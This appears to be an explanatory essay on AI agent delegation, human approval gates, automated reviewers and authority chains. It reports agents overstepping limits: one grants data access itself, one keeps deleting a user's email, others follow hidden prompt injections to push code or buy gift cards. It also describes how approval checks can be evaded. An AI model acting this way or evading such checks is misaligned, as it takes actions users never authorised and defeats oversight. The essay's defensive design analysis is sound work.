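The company wants to buy θ, and the agent wants θ + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. The agent's message is cheap talk, meaning sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody.

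If the company believed exact reports, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6 when the need was 0.5. The company would expect this and stop believing the reports. It can still believe vaguer ones, however. Suppose the agent says only which of several intervals contains θ, and the company buys the midpoint of that interval. When θ is on the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred amount, θ + *b*, must be halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it.

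With a bias of 0.1, each interval is 0.4 longer than the last. Two intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three do not, since even if the first had no length, the others would need 0.4 and 0.8. The agent can therefore say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the company buys 0.15 or 0.65. The average squared error within an interval of length *w* is *w*²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability *w*, so the company's expected loss is:

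(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

If the company lets the agent choose instead, the agent buys θ + 0.1 every time. The company's loss is 0.1², or 0.010, about a third as much. The company accepts a small, predictable excess in return for a decision that uses everything the agent knows.

With a bias of 0.3, each interval would have to be 1.2 longer than the one before, so two cannot fit and the agent's messages contain no information. The company buys 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. It would lose 0.3², or 0.090, by delegating, so it should keep the decision.

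In this case, delegation is better than advice whenever the bias is below about 0.289, the square root of 1/12. Informative advice is possible only when the bias is below 0.25, so the company never does best by keeping the decision and listening to the agent.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed more generally that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the possible need ranged from 0 to 2, deciding without information would lose 0.333, and the company should delegate even with a bias of 0.3.

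### Limits, vetoes and what the agent learns

The company can also delegate up to a limit. With a bias of 0.3, suppose it lets the agent buy anything up to 0.7. For needs below 0.4, the agent buys 0.3 too much. For higher needs it buys 0.7, which is at most 0.3 too much or too little. The company's expected loss is:

0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054

Letting the agent decide up to a limit is better than full delegation or keeping the decision. With a bias of 0.1, the best limit is 0.9, which lowers the loss from 0.010 under full delegation to about 0.0087. A spending limit is useful even to a company that can't judge individual purchases, because it reduces overspending when the agent wants to spend the most.

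Dessein found that keeping a right to veto each purchase usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects vetoes has a reason to propose what the principal will accept, which may reveal less of what the agent knows. A veto helps in the off-switch game because the human knows what the action is worth, whereas in Dessein's model the agent has better information than the principal.

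The case for delegation is weaker if the agent must first decide what to find out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) consider an expert that can investigate its own interests, the principal's, or both. If the expert has the power to decide, it investigates only its own interests. If it has to persuade the principal, it also investigates the principal's interests, because its advice would otherwise have less influence.

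Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, showed that a principal's own information can make an expert's advice less informative. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that sharing control over interacting decisions improves the agent's communication if the activities complement each other and worsens it if they are substitutes.

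### Formal and real authority

A principal may have the right to decide and still have little influence on the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who knows nothing about the options will usually follow an informed agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If she investigates 20% of proposals, and the agent is well informed about 90% of all proposals regardless of which ones she investigates, the agent has real authority over 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9). Transferring formal authority as well can give the agent more reason to gather information, since nobody will overrule it, but the manager can no longer stop a choice she dislikes. An approval step leaves formal authority with a person, but the agent may gain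 most of the real authority if that person rarely examines the requests.

### Whose promise each result needs

| Result | Whose commitment it needs |
|---|---|
| A robot with accurate beliefs waits and accepts a veto | Neither |
| An assistant asks even when acting alone would be worth more | The agent's |
| The agent asks and the human oversees before a dangerous step | Neither, if each expects the other to do its part |
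| An agent with different aims gives vague advice | Neither |
| The principal benefits from the agent's information by delegating | The principal's |
| An agent with different aims reports exactly what it knows | The agent's |

In the off-switch game, a robot can accept a veto without having promised to obey, because the veto changes its estimate of whether the action is good. In the example with a 60% chance of a good action, suppose the human errs 10% of the time. After a veto, the chance that the action is good is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%, so going ahead would be worth about −7. At an error rate of 40%, the chance is 50% and going ahead is worth 0. A robot with accurate beliefs therefore accepts the veto whenever waiting for the human's decision was better than acting immediately. A robot that is wrongly certain the action is good would ignore the veto, so the human could stop it only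 with a switch it can't disable.

An assistant that shares the user's aims can still have a reason to break a rule to ask every time. In the file-deletion example, an assistant with legacy code expects a payoff of 1 from running it and −0.5 from waiting. The user therefore needs either a commitment from the assistant to follow the rule or software that holds the code until she approves it.

Delegation depends on the principal keeping its word. If an agent with a bias of 0.1 buys 0.6, the company can work out that the project needed 0.5 and will want to reduce the order. An agent that expects this will exaggerate, and its choices will become no more informative than cheap talk. The company can prevent this by giving up the power to change orders below the limit. The agent must also be unable to exceed the limit, which a payment system can enforce.

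The company would do even better if the agent could commit to reporting honestly, because the company could then buy exactly what the project needs and lose nothing. With a bias of 0.1, the agent would benefit too, with an expected loss of 0.010 compared with about 0.041 when it can give only vague advice. But the agent would still gain from exaggerating if the company believed it, so the commitment has to hold at the moment of reporting. A developer might try to train an LLM agent to be honest, but the company would then have to trust that training or check enough reports against what the projects actually used.

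## Human approval of agents' actions

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a person's decision before it acts. A company can use one even if it can't be sure the agent reports honestly, but the gate works only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action.

Approval can go wrong even when the person reads the request carefully. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines a procurement employee who confirms her identity with a face scan and approves an agent's order for replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan proves that the right person was present, but she did not approve the changed order.

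### From proposal to execution

Suppose the employee's order is for 10 pumps at €400 each, for delivery to a factory in Lyon. The gate first has to detect that the order needs approval. Software outside the agent should make this decision, because an agent that classified its own actions could label a purchase as a price enquiry. The software has to check what an action will do as well as what it is called, because an agent can write a deletion into a script and then ask only to run the script. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that handles this case by judging the script's contents. The reviewer also treats a chain of commands as a single action.

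The software then saves the order before asking anyone to approve it. The record includes the supplier, quantity, price, address and paying account, along with a unique number and the name of the agent that made the request. Without this record, a restart could lose the request or change it, because a language model may write the order differently the second time. After approval, the software should execute the saved order instead of asking the model to produce it again.

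Next, the software shows the request to the employee. Tsipursky recommends showing the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the records and money at stake, and the consequences of going ahead. A prompt like "Continue with agent action?" leaves out the details she needs to judge the request. The software should build this screen from the saved order, since a summary by the agent might omit the delivery address even when the agent is not being deceptive.

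A request for approval needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the employee doesn't answer. Without a deadline, she might find the request in March and approve an order that made sense in January. The safest rule is to treat silence as a refusal or to escalate the request to someone else with authority. In Electric Elves, early versions of the Friday assistants treated silence as permission to act, and one cancelled a research meeting as a result. An approval also needs its own expiry time. For example, the employee might have three days to answer, but the agent might have only an hour to act once she approves.

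A reviewer can approve an agent's purchase order, refuse it or edit it. If she changes the quantity, the software should save a new version and attach her approval to that version. If the change affects anything else, such as a bulk discount, she needs to see the new total before she approves. A refusal should stay on record, because an agent that can keep resubmitting a bad order will eventually get it approved. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the order each time, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

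The gate also has to check who answered. An agent that works in the employee's browser, where she is already logged in, may be able to click the approve button itself. To prevent this, she should approve through a device or account that the agent can't use. Approval by a second agent is no safer if the first one can give it instructions.

Just before placing the order, the software compares it with the version the employee approved. It can compare digests, short codes calculated from the full text, which change if anyone alters the quantity or address. The software also has to check the current price, budget and stock, because even if the order is unchanged, the supplier may have raised its price or a colleague may have bought the pumps that morning. To avoid a new request for every small price increase, the employee could approve a maximum price, such as €420 a pump.

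Finally, the software has to execute the order only once. If the supplier accepts the order but its confirmation gets lost, the software can't distinguish this from an order that never arrived, and retrying could leave the company with 20 pumps. Marking the approval as used before sending the order prevents a second attempt, but if the software crashes between those two steps, the company gets no pumps. The usual solution is to send the same unique number with each attempt, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat. If the supplier ignores the number, the software has to check with the supplier whether the first order arrived before it tries again.

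### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

Current systems implement different parts of this sequence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets an agent's software, called the client, use tools on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines how a server can get input from the user while handling a request. For example, Model Context Protocol's *input_required* gives sample code for a tool that deploys software only after the operator confirms.

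Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server that needs an answer from the user ends the call and returns its question, usually with a block of saved state, rather than keeping the call open while the user decides (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The client asks the user, then calls the tool again with the answer and the same state. The server doesn't need to remember the first call, but the state passes through software it doesn't control, so the server must protect the state against tampering if it affects authorisation.

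The specification also recommends that the state include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. A server can then reject an answer that arrives late, comes from another user or belongs to a different request. These checks don't stop a client from using the same answer twice before it expires. If an action must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record of used approvals, which brings back some of the storage that the design avoids.

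A user can accept, decline or cancel. Closing the window counts as cancelling, so the server can distinguish a dismissal from a refusal and may ask again later. "Accept" means only that the user submitted the form. In the deployment example, the form has a yes-or-no confirmation field, and a user could submit it with "no" selected, so the server has to check the field as well as the action. A server can also set "yes" as the default, which clients that support defaults should fill in. A user who clicks straight through would then confirm the deployment.

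An MCP server can't verify that a person answered its question. Developers who use MCP's Python toolkit write a function that receives each question and returns an answer, and they can write one that always agrees. The specification recommends that clients include approval controls but doesn't require them. Its URL mode offers more protection, because the user answers on a separate web page and the client doesn't have access to what she enters. In this mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether she finished.

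A server could also keep sending questions until the user gives in. The Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit limits a client to ten rounds of questions by default.

### Pauses in Agent2Agent

MCP's elicitation applies to a single request, while A2A pauses a whole task. Version 1.0 of A2A has an "auth required" state as well as "input required". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent enters the "auth required" state when it needs a credential or a person's approval, and that the agent gives the reason in a message. The client can then supply what the agent needs, negotiate, refuse or pass the request up.

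Entering this state doesn't give the agent permission to do anything, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. The agent therefore can't treat a user's approval of one step as approval of the rest of the task.

A2A specifies when an agent may ask for approval but leaves developers to decide what that approval means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, notes that A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The request is free text, with no field that identifies the operation. AGNTCY's example is "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." A person can understand that sentence, but software can't reliably use it to check that the agent restarts that service and does nothing else.

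AGNTCY suggests an A2A extension in which the caller states the operation, such as "restart", and the service it affects. The receiving agent would use this statement only to narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it. No such extension existed when AGNTCY made the proposal.

### Durable waits in workflow software

An approval may take days, and the program that needs it may not run for that long. Workflow software handles this by saving a program's progress after each step and resuming from the last saved step. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function, *waitForApproval*, that can pause a workflow for months without keeping an agent running.

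In Cloudflare's example, an employee submits an expense claim. The workflow checks that the amount is positive, saves the claim and waits up to seven days for a decision. A separate timer sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24. If nobody answers within seven days, the workflow defaults to the safe outcome: it stops with an error and leaves the expense unprocessed.

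The workflow then processes the claim that it saved before the wait, so the agent can't alter the amount after approval. But the example doesn't check for other changes, such as another system having already paid the claim. It also takes the approver's name from whoever calls the approval function, so an agent that could call the function could approve its own claim under a manager's name. A developer who starts from the example has to add a check on the caller's identity.

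### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than an expense system does. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which the agent asks before every file change and every shell command. Users can write rules that allow some of these actions, or turn the prompts off completely. A third option, auto mode, sends riskier actions to a language model for review. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans.

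In auto mode, the software allows actions that only read files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer. A fast first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one blocked. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

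When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. This limits how often an agent can try again, though 20 attempts still give it several chances to find a version the reviewer wrongly allows.

| Mechanism | What waits | What an approval covers | What the developer or user must add |
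|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | One request, which the client sends again | That request | Evidence that a person answered, and a record of used approvals |
| A2A "auth required" | A task | Undefined by the protocol | Scope, expiry and revocation |
| Cloudflare workflow | A saved program | The program's next steps | A check on the approver's identity and on changed circumstances |
| Claude Code prompts | One action | That action, or similar ones if the user chooses | Narrow rules for actions that need no prompt |

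### When a subagent needs approval

An orchestrator may lack the authority to approve a subagent's action. AGNTCY gives the example of an on-call engineer who asks an orchestrator to find out why a shop's checkout has slowed and to fix it if that is safe. If the orchestrator passes the job to a subagent, the subagent might decide to restart the payment service. Under A2A, the subagent then changes its task's status to "auth required", and the orchestrator can do the same with its own task. The request reaches the engineer, whose answer is passed back to the subagent.

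When a subagent asks to restart a production server, the engineer deciding whether to approve it needs to see both the request and the goal she originally set. A restart may be sensible in general but too risky during a sale, and only the goal explains why the subagent requested it. The orchestrator should pass on the subagent's exact request and add any explanation separately, because a paraphrase may lose a detail that matters, such as the word "production". The orchestrator can answer factual questions, such as which server is slow, and it can refuse the restart, but it shouldn't approve the restart unless the engineer has given it that authority.

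A request can also go out of date while a subagent waits for approval. Another subagent may fix the checkout some other way, and the restart would then interrupt customers unnecessarily. The software has to check the state of the service after the engineer answers, even if the wording of the request hasn't changed.

Subagents cause a different problem for an automated reviewer. In Claude Code, a subagent's reviewer sees the orchestrator's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so if the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete some files, the deletion looks like something the user asked for. Anthropic's reviewer checks the instructions when the orchestrator hands over the task, while it can still compare them with the user's messages, and it can block the handover. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, in case the subagent was misled by text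 it read. This second check only adds a warning to the results, because the subagent has already acted.

AGNTCY's gate notifies a person on their registered device, naming the calling agent, the agent or tool it is trying to use, and the operation. Neither this gate nor A2A's chain of pauses gives the subagent a credential that proves to other systems what the engineer approved. Such a credential requires further rules for passing authority between agents.

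### What a high approval rate means

Even a perfectly built approval gate relies on the person to notice a bad request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click through without reviewing each command.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous requests. If 97% of requests are acceptable, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97%. One refuses all 10 dangerous requests, along with 20 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. The other refuses 30 requests at random and on average stops 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

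Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but plans and commands aren't directly comparable. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, while she has little reason to reject a command that runs the project's tests.

The ways users avoid permission prompts are more informative. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is almost the same as letting it run any command. Many users evidently don't think the prompts are worth the interruption, though these figures don't measure how carefully people read the prompts that remain.

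### Tests of whether people notice

To find out whether approvers pay attention, researchers need to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

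Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the pattern that approval fatigue would produce. But they missed about 83% even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Reducing the number of prompts would probably help, though not enough.

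Adding the testers' decisions to the software reviewer's would have made little difference. Testers caught only six commands that the software allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The commands that the software missed were also harder for people to notice, as testers caught about 15% of the commands it blocked and 5% of those it allowed. People might do better if software sent them only a few doubtful cases, but the study didn't test that.

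The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. People protecting their own files may read more closely. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did best in the comparison. The catch rate alone doesn't measure a reviewer's quality, since one that blocked everything would score 100%. But in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, Anthropic found that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, low enough to make the 89% catch rate meaningful.

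Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), some participants in a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed some of its wrong advice even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. An approver whose agent has been right 200 times has a similar reason to stop checking, and usually has no reliable instruments to check the agent against.

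Anthropic also had a model grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The flagged sessions also may not represent other sessions.

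### How approval changes with experience

Users can supervise an agent without approving each action by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

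Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. An agent that never stops for approval may do more in each turn, which gives the user more opportunities to interrupt. People who disliked working with the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, so the experienced group may always have been more willing to trust it. Users also interrupt for reasons besides safety. In 32% of interruptions, they added technical context or corrected a mistake, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

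Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that results can improve while people intervene less, but the models and the software also improved over those months. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions monitoring prevented, so it can't show whether monitoring is safer than approval.

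In the data from other companies' agents, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. A person may therefore check every one-line edit but leave a long job mostly unsupervised, even though it has more opportunities for harm.

### Approve everything, or only what is risky

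The main argument for approving every action is accountability. If a payment is wrong, the company can see who authorised it and what that person saw. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, an adviser on business AI, says companies should name the person responsible and let that person object without penalty. Approvers who get into trouble for delaying work are likely to approve actions they should question.

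Recording who approved an action is less useful if that person could not have judged the request. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers would have been recorded as approving a dangerous command. Holding approvers responsible might make them more careful, but it might also let the company blame an employee for failing at a review that hardly anyone could do well. Fern Halper, an analyst interviewed by TechTarget, says that people who only review an agent's work may gradually lose the knowledge they need to review it.

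A company can limit approval to actions that could do serious harm. Leiva would let agents make decisions that follow clear rules, and have people review exceptions and make legal and ethical decisions. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of actions by other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would request it about eight times in 1,000 actions, few enough for the approver to consider each request carefully.

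This depends on classifying actions correctly, and the name of an action often isn't enough to do that. Uploading code is routine if it goes to the company's private storage and a leak if it goes to a public site. A reversible action can also do lasting harm, for example if someone copies confidential data before the agent takes it down. Anthropic's figure came from a model's judgement of each action in isolation, so it could also miss harm that built up over several steps.

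Automated review avoids fatigue but makes its own mistakes. When Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but inferred permission that the user hadn't given. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one, an error that A2A's rule about later messages guards against.

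People can also design attacks to get past a particular reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The attacks were meant to be unusually hard, so the miss rate in ordinary work may be lower, but an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

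Anthropic describes auto mode, its automated review of agents' actions, as an improvement for users who would otherwise turn off approval prompts, but possibly a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated reviewer should always refuse some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

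Monitoring requires fewer decisions than approval, but the person has to act in time. If an agent deletes one file a second and its user takes 20 seconds to notice and press stop, she loses 20 files. That may be acceptable if she has a backup, but the same delay is too long for a bank transfer, where the first action does all the harm. The stop control also has to work without the agent's cooperation, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw ignored her messages and kept deleting her email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) also warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

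The best approval process depends on the action. Software can allow actions that are easy to undo, block those nobody should take, and have an automated reviewer check most of the rest. A person can then decide the few cases where the stakes are high and she knows something relevant that the software may not, such as whether the company still wants a purchase to go ahead. Cognizant, a technology services company, is moving toward this arrangement. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that people must sign off on transactions that meet certain legal, regulatory or ethical criteria, and that agents are making more of the other decisions as trust grows. Some of its agents check the work of others and call in a person when a transaction looks unusual.

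### Oversight required by law

Some laws and policies require human oversight of algorithms without evidence that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable. Officials can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

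His argument concerns government decisions such as pretrial detention, where an error can take away someone's freedom. It also applies to agents in companies when a person's approval is the main reason for allowing a risky action. It is weaker when approval is one of several protections, or when mistakes are easy to reverse.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

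Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 usually doesn't cover ordinary coding agents, but it would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants.

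The rules don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, so a developer who relies on human approval still needs evidence that the approvers notice mistakes. Tsipursky recommends a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes one of the terms. The company can count how many approvers notice the change and check whether the software cancels the original approval. The simulation should also include harmless requests, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything would pass.

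## Authority along a chain of agents

When an engineer approves a subagent's request to restart a server, the subagent still has to prove to the server that she approved it. This is harder when a request passes through several agents and ends at another company, as it does when agents buy things.

Suppose Ines, an office manager, asks her assistant agent to furnish a meeting room. The assistant leaves the chairs to a specialist buying agent, which orders them from an online shop. Each link in this delegation chain passes on a task, some limits, a credential and an expiry time:

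| Link | Task | Limits | Credential | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines to assistant | Furnish the meeting room | €3,000, four approved shops | A token from Ines that names the assistant | Friday, 18:00 |
| Assistant to buying agent | Buy 12 chairs | €2,400, two of those shops, no further delegation | A narrower token that names Ines and both agents | Thursday, 18:00 |
| Buying agent to shop | Supply 12 chairs of one model | €2,280, delivery to Ines's office | A payment authorisation for this order | In 30 minutes |

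A token is a short piece of data with a digital signature, which lets a service check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. The shop needs to know that somebody with the right to spend the money authorised this order, but it doesn't need to know about the meeting room.

### Narrowing authority at each link

Attenuation is the rule that the authority an agent passes on may be narrower than its own but never wider. The buying agent's authority is therefore whatever remains after every limit above it:

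buying agent's authority = Ines's own authority ∩ Ines's limits ∩ the assistant's limits

If the assistant mistakenly wrote a limit of €5,000, the buying agent could still spend only €3,000, as long as the service checking the order looked at the whole chain. A service that looked only at the last token would accept orders up to €5,000.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that carry all the earlier limits with them. Their proposal builds on macaroons, a token design from 2014. The payment system creates the original token with a secret key. Each party that adds a limit computes a new signature from the old one, and passes on only the new one:

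s<sub>0</sub> = H(key, token number)

s<sub>1</sub> = H(s<sub>0</sub>, "at most €3,000")

s<sub>2</sub> = H(s<sub>1</sub>, "at most €2,400, chairs only")

H is a keyed hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The buying agent receives s<sub>2</sub> and can't compute s<sub>1</sub> from it, so it can add limits but not remove them. If it adds "at most €5,000", the payment system applies all three limits, so the payment can't exceed the lowest one.

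Attenuation limits each grant but not the total. The assistant could give €2,400 to the agent buying chairs and another €2,400 to an agent buying tables. Each grant is within Ines's €3,000, but together they exceed it by €1,800. To prevent this, the payment system has to keep one running total of all spending under Ines's authority.

The rule also needs a way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for sums of money and nested folders, but it is unclear whether permission to edit one budget is narrower than permission to read every budget. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) leaves this ordering to the designer of each application.

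### Delegations as a graph

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei object to relying on tokens alone. A token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change, and a long chain needs tokens nested inside other tokens. Their framework instead records each delegation as a link in a graph, and a central service searches the graph whenever an agent tries to do something. The framework is compositional, meaning a company can add it to its existing access rules without rewriting them.

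Under these rules, an agent may view a document only if three things are true:

- A person has permission to view the document.
- An unbroken series of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project or department, that covers the document.

A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent work inside the company network. Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can get access unless it meets all three requirements, as long as the company's existing rules are suitably structured. They also prove that adding the framework doesn't change what people themselves can access.

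In one example, a developer called Alice delegates to a planning agent, which has one agent read documents and another change code. A design document contains a malicious instruction to push the project's code to production. The reading agent may try to follow the instruction, but the attempt fails because that agent has no authority over the code.

The core rules use one delegation relation for every permission, so if Alice can edit the documents as well as view them, this protection requires the designer to add a condition that keeps the reading agent from editing. The protection also depends on the planning agent not being misled. If the reading agent reports that the project requires a push to production, the planning agent may delegate that push to the coding agent, and every check will pass.

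### Depth limits, joint approval and revocation

Ines may trust her assistant to choose a buying agent without trusting the buying agent to choose another agent. A depth limit, K, expresses this. If K is 0, the assistant can't delegate at all, and if K is 1, it can delegate but the agents it chooses can't. K limits only the length of the chain, so an assistant with K at 1 could still delegate to 100 agents.

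Tomašev and colleagues also suggest controlling which permissions an agent may grant. An agent that can do a job well may be a poor judge of whether another agent can. They propose that such an agent consult an outside verifier before passing on any authority.

For a large purchase, the company might require several people to approve the delegation. Suppose each approver wrongly approves a bad request 10% of the time, independently of the others. If two people must both approve, a bad request succeeds 1% of the time. If any two of three people can approve, so that one can be on holiday, a bad request succeeds 2.8% of the time. The approvers' mistakes won't be independent if they all read the same misleading summary.

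Ibrahim and Li only sketch these two features. They would implement a depth limit with a separate relation for each level of the chain. Joint approval would need another component to confirm that enough people had agreed before recording the delegation, because the graph's rules have no general way to count approvals.

Revocation is simpler in a graph. If Ines deletes her delegation to the assistant, the next check fails for the assistant and for every agent whose authority came through it. A termination message in Smith's contract net ended subcontracts in much the same way. But an agent keeps its access if another valid chain leads to it, for example from one of Ines's colleagues, so the company has to remove every chain to cut that agent off.

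Tokens that have left the company are harder to revoke. If Ines cancels at 10:00, and the shop accepts the buying agent's token until 11:00 without checking whether it is still valid, the agent can keep buying for an hour. A shorter token lifetime reduces this risk but requires more frequent renewals. Tomašev and colleagues would also make revocation automatic, so that suspicious behaviour by one agent immediately invalidates the active tokens along its chain.

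Ibrahim and Li measured how much their framework slows down access checks in OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, using artificial data that resembled Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the framework. Mean times rose more, to as much as 2.2 times the original, because a few checks were very slow.

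Some of that increase may have come from the test itself, because a fifth of the operations with the framework added new delegations to the graph, while the comparison runs only checked permissions. The delegation chains were also short, with at most two agents after the first. The tests show that the checks are fast enough to use, but they don't measure how much harm the checks would prevent, because the tests involved no language models or attacks.

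### The confused deputy

Suppose the buying agent works for the whole company and can charge any department's account. While comparing chairs, it reads a product page with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards on the marketing budget. If it complies, the shop will see a valid credential and a normal order. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its privileges for the wrong party. Tomašev and colleagues trace the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy.

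The steering need not be malicious. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a test of an assistant his team had built that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access itself.

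Vuppala's remedy is to delegate one task instead of a role. In his example, an employee called Emily asks for permission to view a dashboard. The system records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, submitting one request for viewing access. A separate service grants access using the details in the approved record, not the agent's messages. The agent never has that service's credential, so its attempt to grant access fails however urgent Emily's message sounds.

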